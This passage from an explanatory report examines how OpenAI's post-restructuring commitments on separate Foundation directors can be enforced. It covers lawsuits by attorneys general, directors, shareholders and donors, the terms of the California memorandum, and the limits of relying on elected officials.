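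Both states settled for two separate directors, which is a weakness because two directors can ask questions, put objections on record and join a majority, but can't form one. On a board of 11, the Foundation would need six directors without company seats to remove a company director without another company director's vote.

The two states' independence rule does not fill this gap. It requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent of management and free of relationships that could compromise their judgement, but the company's own board decides who meets that test.

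### Who can sue

Seat rules are only as good as the people who can take a breach to court. At OpenAI the possibilities are limited.

| Who | What they can try to enforce | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | The Foundation directors' duties and the 2025 commitments | Has to choose to act |
| Director | A valid election or removal | Has no case if a majority followed the rules |
| Company shareholder | The balance between profit and mission | Needs a large stake and faces a lenient test |
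| Donor | Promises attached to a gift | Has to prove that the promises bind the charity |
| Member of the public | Nothing directly | Can only complain to an attorney general |

Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who for the OpenAI Foundation are all of humanity. She and California's attorney general can hold the Foundation's directors to their duties when the directors use the Foundation's powers. Fried and Reiter think this would let the attorneys general intervene if the Foundation appointed company directors who act against the mission, or failed to remove such directors.

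A director can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to decide whether someone's election or removal was valid. That would help Kolter or Christiano if colleagues removed either of them without a proper vote, but not if a majority followed the bylaws. The court would decide who holds the seat, not whether the removal served the mission.

Shareholders who want to sue over how directors balance profit and mission must meet Delaware's 2% ownership minimum, a stake worth about $10 billion at the October 2025 valuation. A stock market listing would lower the minimum to $2 million and greatly increase the number of possible plaintiffs, though most of them would probably sue for more profit, not more caution. Courts would also uphold an informed and disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgement would approve it. The Foundation is the largest shareholder with a duty to the mission, but because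 the two boards overlap, its directors would mostly be suing themselves.

Musk's lawsuit was the main attempt at enforcement by a donor. A federal jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, and the judge dismissed his claims. The verdict left the two states' agreements with OpenAI in force. It did not decide whether OpenAI had complied with them, because Musk had sued over earlier conduct.

Even so, the public learned more about OpenAI's oversight from the trial than from the states' agreements. The trial produced Kolter's testimony about the two delays and revealed the details of the bylaw on dismissing the chief executive. Musk, who owns a competing AI company, had his own reasons to sue. Rivals can provide useful scrutiny, but nobody can rely on them to sue over the next broken promise.

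### What California can enforce

The California memorandum has no expiry date, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fines and lists no remedies, so a judge would have to decide what to do about, for example, a missed deadline for appointing a separate director. An order to appoint one seems most likely. The attorney general also reserved all his other rights and relied on OpenAI's information being accurate, so he may be able to bring a larger claim if it was not.

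The only parties to the agreement are the attorney general and the Foundation. Many of the promises concern what the company will do, such as publishing an annual report on its progress towards the mission, but the company itself is not a party. If the company broke one of these promises, California would probably have to sue the Foundation for failing to make it comply. The lawyer who signed for the Foundation was a deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company, and so worked for the business that the Foundation was promising to oversee.

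Members of a Foundation board committee must also be available to meet the California attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff must be available every quarter. Officials can use these meetings to ask about a removal or a missing director before a dispute reaches court. The content of the meetings is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials raise these questions.

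### Relying on an elected official

The case for enforcement by attorneys general is that they are outside the company. Altman cannot dismiss them, shareholders cannot amend their powers, and staff cannot make them back down by threatening to join Microsoft. They have already won an important concession from OpenAI, without which the nonprofit would have lost control of the company.

The attorneys general had unusual leverage during the restructuring because OpenAI wanted to complete a transaction and needed them not to object. Now that the restructuring is finished, an attorney general who is unhappy with the result has to bring a case and win it. A stock market listing would not necessarily restore that leverage, because it requires 21 days' notice only if it changes the company's mission, the Class N rights or control of the company.

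Money and staff also limit enforcement by the attorneys general. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025) quotes a spokesman for Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, as saying that such intervention "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals. Jennings hired a Manhattan law firm and financial analysts from the investment bank Moelis to support the official in charge of the talks. California can charge the Foundation for experts who review the transactions that need 21 days' notice, but the memorandum provides no such funding for routine monitoring or for a lawsuit.

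Enforcement also depends on the attorney general's willingness to sue. Jennings has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom", and California's Rob Bonta promised to keep a close eye on OpenAI. But voters choose the attorney general in both states, and a successor may have other priorities or owe something to the industry. The California memorandum opens with several paragraphs on the jobs, tax revenue and economic growth that OpenAI brings to the state, and its first commitment is that the company will keep its headquarters there. An official who values those benefits may hesitate to bring a case that could drive the company away.

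Involving two states reduces this risk, because a lenient attorney general in one cannot release OpenAI from its commitments to the other. If both were willing, though, the terms could change quietly. The California memorandum requires no public notice, hearing or court approval for an amendment, so an attorney general and the Foundation could agree to drop the rule on separate directors before anyone outside could object. Requiring OpenAI to publish proposed changes and wait for comments would be a very small burden. Because only the attorney general can sue, it would also give the public at least some time to put pressure on that official.
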